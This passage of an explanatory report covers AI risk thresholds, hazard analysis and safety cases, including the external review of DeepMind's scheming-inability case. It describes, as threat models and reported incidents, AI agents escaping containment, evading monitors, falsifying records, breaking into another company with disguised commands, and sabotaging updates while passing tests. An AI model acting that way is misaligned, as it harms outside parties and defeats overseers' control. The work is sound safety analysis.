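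The required rigour depends on the severity rating, so a wrong rating can weaken all the safety work that follows. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system as less than catastrophic and let the system rely on one sensor. False readings from that sensor contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers an individual worker's yearly chance of death intolerable if it is above 1 in 1,000. For a member of the public, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Below about 1 in a million, it rarely asks for further reductions. Between these levels, the owner has to keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth.

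Accidents that kill many people at once have separate limits. The British regulator considers a yearly chance above 1 in 5,000 intolerable for an accident that kills 50 or more. Dutch guidance for a hazardous site limits the yearly chance of N or more deaths to

1/(1,000 × N²).

The two rules differ greatly when extended to a disaster that kills a million people, though neither was written for one that large. If the British limit falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, it allows such a disaster once in 100 million years. The Dutch formula allows it once in 10¹⁵ years, which is ten million times stricter. Choosing between them depends on how much worse people think one huge disaster is than many small ones with the same total deaths, and more data wouldn't settle that.

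### Thresholds and hazard scales for AI

Nobody has agreed on limits like these for AI. A risk threshold would set a maximum probability for a given amount of harm, as the 1 in 20,000 cap in the RobotCorp example did. Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which depend on what a model can do. Google DeepMind, for example, tests its models against "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment. Testers can check an ability much more easily than they can estimate the chance of a disaster, but they can't infer how likely an attack is just from knowing that a model could help an attacker.

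People also disagree about which disasters are big enough to count. A bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 would apply at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) defines the threshold as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Neither definition includes a maximum probability, so a developer could adopt either and still not know whether a one-in-a-million risk of such a disaster was acceptable.

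*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), a US policy proposal, proposes a common hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels and the safeguards each one requires. Officials would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners working inside AI companies would check whether each model's safeguards matched its level. Military contractors that knowingly hid serious risks could face penalties.

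The proposal is modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. A nuclear facility's category depends mainly on the amount and type of radioactive material it holds, and a laboratory's level depends largely on the germs it handles. Both reflect the danger before safeguards, so officials can assign them without estimating the chance of an accident. This would be especially useful for AI, where such estimates are poor.

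But a model's abilities are harder to measure than a quantity of plutonium, because they depend on the tools it has and how hard testers try to bring them out. The same model could also belong at different levels in a sealed data centre and in a power company's control room. Six months is probably long enough to write a useful first version, but not to settle how to measure what the levels depend on.

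The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a narrower scale that grades jailbreaks by how much ability an attacker gains, how widely the method works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). This scale resembles the scoring system that security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, 2026) also includes principles for grading AI risks. A developer that sells in China and elsewhere could end up with two grades for the same model.

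### Two ways to look for hazards

A threshold is useful only if engineers know what could go wrong. Suppose a company makes control software for power stations and uses an AI agent to write and send out 1,000 updates a year. The company wants to know how this could cause a large blackout.

Probabilistic risk assessment follows a chain of events and multiplies the probabilities along it, each one assuming that the earlier events have happened. For one update, the engineers might estimate that

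- the agent writes an update that would shut down many stations: 1 in 100
- the automatic tests miss it: 1 in 50
- the engineer who reviews it also misses it: 1 in 10
- operators can't undo it before the lights go out: 1 in 20

The product is 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05, or one in a million per update. With 1,000 updates a year, the annual chance of a blackout is about 0.1%. If the reviewer missed one bad update in 20 instead of one in 10, that risk would halve.

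Systems-theoretic analysis starts from who controls what, and looks for commands that would be dangerous even if nothing had broken. In the best-known version, which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, engineers first list the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of every controller, the commands it gives and the information it gets back. For each command they look for four kinds of danger:

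| How a command can be dangerous | Example for the update agent |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the system needs it | The agent holds back an urgent repair because an unrelated test keeps failing |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | The agent restarts a station during a heatwave, when the grid has no power to spare |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent updates every station at once, and they all restart together |
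| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent stops halfway, leaving stations with versions that can't work together |

Finally, the engineers look for reasons each of these might happen. The agent might restart a station in a heatwave because nobody connected it to the weather forecast.

An update with no bugs could still cause all the harm in the last three rows. The probability calculation left these cases out because it covered only chains of events that begin with a faulty update. The diagram may also show that the reviewing engineer reads a summary written by the agent. If the summary leaves out the fault, the engineer might miss nine in ten bad updates instead of one in ten, and the yearly risk would rise to 0.9%.

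The systems-theoretic method doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, so it can produce a long list of hazards with no indication of which to fix first. It also depends on the imagination of whoever draws the diagram. Probabilistic assessment has found important dangers that designers had neglected. A 1975 American study of reactor accidents concluded that small leaks contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that reactors were designed to withstand. Four years later, a small leak led to the meltdown at Three Mile Island.

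The power company could use the diagram to find hazards, then estimate probabilities where it has data. Some hazards can be limited without an estimate. For example, a rule that only 5% of stations can receive an update on the same day limits the damage from a faulty update or from a correct one sent at a bad time. If the agent were trying to cause a blackout, multiplying those four probabilities would be badly misleading, because the agent would choose an update it expected to pass the tests. The 5% rule would still limit the damage, as long as the agent couldn't change it.

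### Khlaaf's criticism of borrowed methods

AI developers have borrowed many of their methods from other fields, and some specialists think they chose the wrong ones. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) first objects to methods designed for hardware. One is failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list a machine's parts, the ways each part can fail and the consequences. This works for a pump that wears out at random after a known average time. Software failures come from design rather than wear, so they recur under the same conditions until someone changes the design. A list of failing parts also misses dangers that arise only when the parts interact.

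Reliability engineers have long answered part of this by pointing out that a program's flaws may not change, but the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably, so testers can still measure a failure rate, as in the pharmacy's trial. But that rate doesn't apply to inputs an attacker chooses or to a retrained model, and these are the cases where catastrophic harm is most worrying.

Khlaaf also thinks developers rely too much on threat modelling from computer security, which aims to protect a system from its surroundings. Safety is concerned with the harm a system can do to its surroundings. A company could therefore write an excellent threat model for its weights without ever considering whom its model might hurt.

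One argument for threat modelling is that a capable agent may itself behave like an attacker. The agents that broke into Hugging Face searched for weaknesses and disguised their commands, as threat models describe. But the main victim was an outside company. A threat model would have helped only if it had treated the agents as possible attackers and outsiders as possible victims, so Khlaaf's distinction is still useful. Khlaaf also accepts that a security threat can count as a safety hazard.

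A third objection concerns alignment. Making a system do what people intend is a requirement, but Khlaaf argues that it is separate from safety, because a system that does exactly what its owner wants can still hurt somebody else. For example, a self-driving car has to move into the correct lane before a turn, but a separate safety requirement forbids the move if it would make another driver brake, accelerate or swerve sharply. Alignment researchers could reply that some models can work around their safeguards, so a model's goals affect whether the safeguards hold. That makes alignment part of the evidence for safety, though the two remain distinct.

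Khlaaf would begin by describing the conditions in which a system is meant to work, known as its operational design domain. For a self-driving car, these might be dry roads in daylight at speeds below 40 miles an hour. Khlaaf considers risk assessment intractable for general-purpose models because they have too many possible uses and nobody has defined such conditions for them. Developers can hardly list every use of a chatbot, but they could describe the conditions for a particular product, or for a training run in a sealed data centre.

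### Claims, evidence and attempts at refutation

A safety case brings this work together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It starts with a claim, such as "the hospital's water tank won't overflow this year". The argument divides the claim into smaller ones, each supported by evidence such as a proof or an inspection. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. If the evidence is a proof about the pump, for example, one defeater is that rain could come in through a broken lid. The owner can answer it by having the lid inspected or by weakening the claim.

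Safety cases spread through British industry after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. A public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator argue that its own installation was safe, instead of merely following rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that AI companies adopt the method and that governments encourage them to share the results. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024), published at Britain's AI Security Institute, provides a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to carry out dangerous cyberattacks.

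Writing a safety case doesn't make a system safer if the people writing it have already decided that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a thirty-year record must be safe. The main protection against this kind of assumption is a determined search for defeaters, which are reasons the safety case might be wrong.

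### A short case for an isolated training run

Suppose a developer wants to train a powerful model for 30 days in an isolated computer cluster. The developer claims that the chance of the model causing severe harm outside the cluster during the run is at most 1 in 10,000. Severe harm means at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A separate case covers theft of the weights by outsiders.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
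|---|---|---|
| A. The model can affect the outside world only through a network or through files that staff take out | Design documents and an independent inspection | A hidden channel that nobody thought of |
| B. The chance that it reaches an outside network is at most 1% (**weakest step**) | No live internet access, hardened virtual machines, and a red team that can no longer get out | The new model finds a flaw that the red team couldn't |
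| C. If it gets out, the chance that monitors and staff fail to stop it in time is at most 0.5% | 600 staged escapes, all stopped in time | A real escape looks different, or the model falsifies the records |
| D. The chance that the files cause severe harm is at most 1 in 20,000 | Only measurements in a fixed format may leave, and simple software checks them | The checking software has a bug |

If claim A holds, the total risk is at most

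0.01 × 0.005 + 0.00005 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. The 600 staged escapes in claim C come from the rule of three.

Claim B is the weakest step because its evidence doesn't support a figure of 1%. A red team's failure to escape shows that a few skilled attackers ran out of ideas, but the model may become more skilled than they are during the 30 days. To establish that figure from experience, the developer would need about 300 similar runs without an escape, by the rule of three, which would take 25 years if done one after another. OpenAI's testing agents found ways through barriers the company had already strengthened, which is a good reason to doubt that the next search would find nothing.

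If the true chance of an escape is 20%, the total risk rises to about 1 in 950, more than ten times the limit. Claims B and C might also fail together, because a model clever enough to escape is probably better than most at evading monitors. If such a model evades them half the time, the risk is about 1 in 200, even when escapes are as rare as claim B requires.

More red-teaming would help, but it wouldn't turn the 1% into a measurement. The developer could instead physically disconnect the cluster and check more closely what people carry in and out. It could also gather evidence from smaller runs first, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes. Otherwise, the developer has to admit that the case doesn't support 1 in 10,000. Even a sound case would cover only the run itself, not the release of the trained model.

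### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI intends the safety documentation it began asking for in September 2026 to develop into arguments of this kind. In its guidelines, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings complexity nobody has seen before.

The documentation has to cover alignment, containment and monitoring. A Chinese press report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes how OpenAI plans to challenge it:

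1. A member of another team writes a dissent report that looks for gaps in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
2. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
3. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
4. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new vulnerability, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect.

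The automatic pause wouldn't have helped in June 2026, when staff answered an alert and let the test continue. The dissent report is the most valuable part, because it gives someone the job of trying to refute the case. But the reviewers all work for a company that wants to finish training its model. A veto is useful only if they agree on how much risk is too much, or if at least one of them is willing to be unpopular.

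Dissent also depends on whether employees feel safe. Weeks after the guidelines appeared, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme, and Tomek Korbak, who had worked on the British template. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and write that they followed the company's norms at the time. They worry that colleagues no longer know what they may discuss with outside experts. The letter gives only one side of a dispute, but if employees share that worry, they may write more cautious dissent reports.

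### What outside reviewers found in DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025, which gave outsiders a rare chance to test one. It claimed that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, when used inside the company. The argument had two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, which means understanding its own circumstances, such as whether someone is monitoring it.
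2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. Six people from City St George's, University of London, and two AI safety organisations reviewed the case for about a day a week over three months. They praised DeepMind for its clear argument and for publishing its tests, then looked for ways to refute the argument.

They used real accidents to argue against the first premise. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a software mistake at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Each company could quickly affect a large number of machines or trades, and the ordinary checks failed even though nobody was being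 stealthy.

The Knight Capital loss was too small to be severe under the reviewers' definition. The CrowdStrike outage was large enough, and this one counterexample refutes DeepMind's supporting claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind's case concerned a model that pursues a hidden goal. But such a model could make the same kind of change on purpose and might need to hide its intention only once.

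The reviewers were also concerned about criticality, which means how much depends on the system working safely. They borrowed a method from carmakers that considers how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether someone could control it. Severity was high by definition, because DeepMind's case was about severe harm. Exposure could be high, because the case covered "internal deployment" without making clear whether this included all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. Control was uncertain, because the model might evade oversight. Together, these factors suggested high criticality, which in other industries would require specialised development and several independent protections.

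DeepMind provided no criticality analysis of its own. It also didn't define severe harm, describe the system's tools and safeguards in enough detail, or explain what would make its case expire. The last gap may be the most serious, because the case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, including situational awareness, which developers are working to increase because it makes models more useful.

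*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. An exploratory paper doesn't need the rigour of an aircraft certificate. But if DeepMind relied on the safety case for a decision, the missing definitions were a serious flaw, because nobody can judge whether the evidence is strong enough without knowing what harm it is supposed to rule out.

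### How AI assurance might go wrong

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, see similar gaps across the field. They think the people doing AI assurance might address the wrong risks, use inadequate methods for the right ones, or fail to explain their claims to the public.

On the first point, they argue that governments and companies focus too narrowly on malicious people with extremely capable systems. AI that is only fairly capable could also do great damage, for instance by causing unemployment or filling the world with mediocre information until people stop trusting institutions. Such harm could be very large and hard to reverse, but because it would build up from millions of small effects, limiting the worst single failure would do little to prevent it.

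Bloomfield and Rushby compare AI safety methods with the usual eight steps for building a critical system, in which engineers describe the surroundings, state what the system should do, look for hazards, set safety requirements, confirm that these cover the hazards, specify a design, verify it and write the overall case. They say guaranteed safe AI covers only the description of the surroundings, the safety requirements and the verification. The steps it leaves out include the search for hazards, the check that the requirements are complete, and the case itself, which they consider the hardest steps and the most likely to fail. The corporate safety frameworks they examined did worse, relying on weak methods such as red-teaming and on further training of the model, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

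They also want developers to define the system more broadly. American aviation regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software on its own, because a program is safe or unsafe only as part of a particular machine. For AI, the system would include the people who use the AI and the way it receives updates.

General-purpose models make this difficult, as Bloomfield and Rushby accept. The company that trains one doesn't know where its customers will use it, so it can't complete the first five steps alone. The power company has to do the hazard analysis for its own update agent, and it needs the developer to tell it what it can safely assume about the model. Developers can and should complete these steps for their own training runs, because there they control the surroundings and choose the tools.

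### Which research specialists would fund

Better arguments need better evidence, and research money is limited. In May 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published a survey of 53 specialists on 105 areas of research into AI reliability and security. For each area, respondents rated how far they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

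Fifty-three specialists rated research areas on how important they were and how likely they were to progress. Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow had the highest combined rating. Six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or deceiving people. Practical work on testing and monitoring generally ranked above theoretical work. All but one of the specialists rated at least one area as both important and likely to progress.

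These rankings are informed opinions about where the next $10 million might help. They don't show which protections work, so a developer couldn't cite them as evidence in a safety case. The specialists weren't a random sample of the field, and people may overrate their own subject. The second statement also favours quick, cheap projects over slow or expensive ones, such as building tamper-proof hardware, even if the slow or expensive ones would eventually reduce the risk more.

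The specialists also gave these answers before AI agents broke into another company and before AI systems were writing millions of lines of proofs. The same people might now expect faster progress from formal verification and give a higher priority to research on containing groups of cooperating agents.
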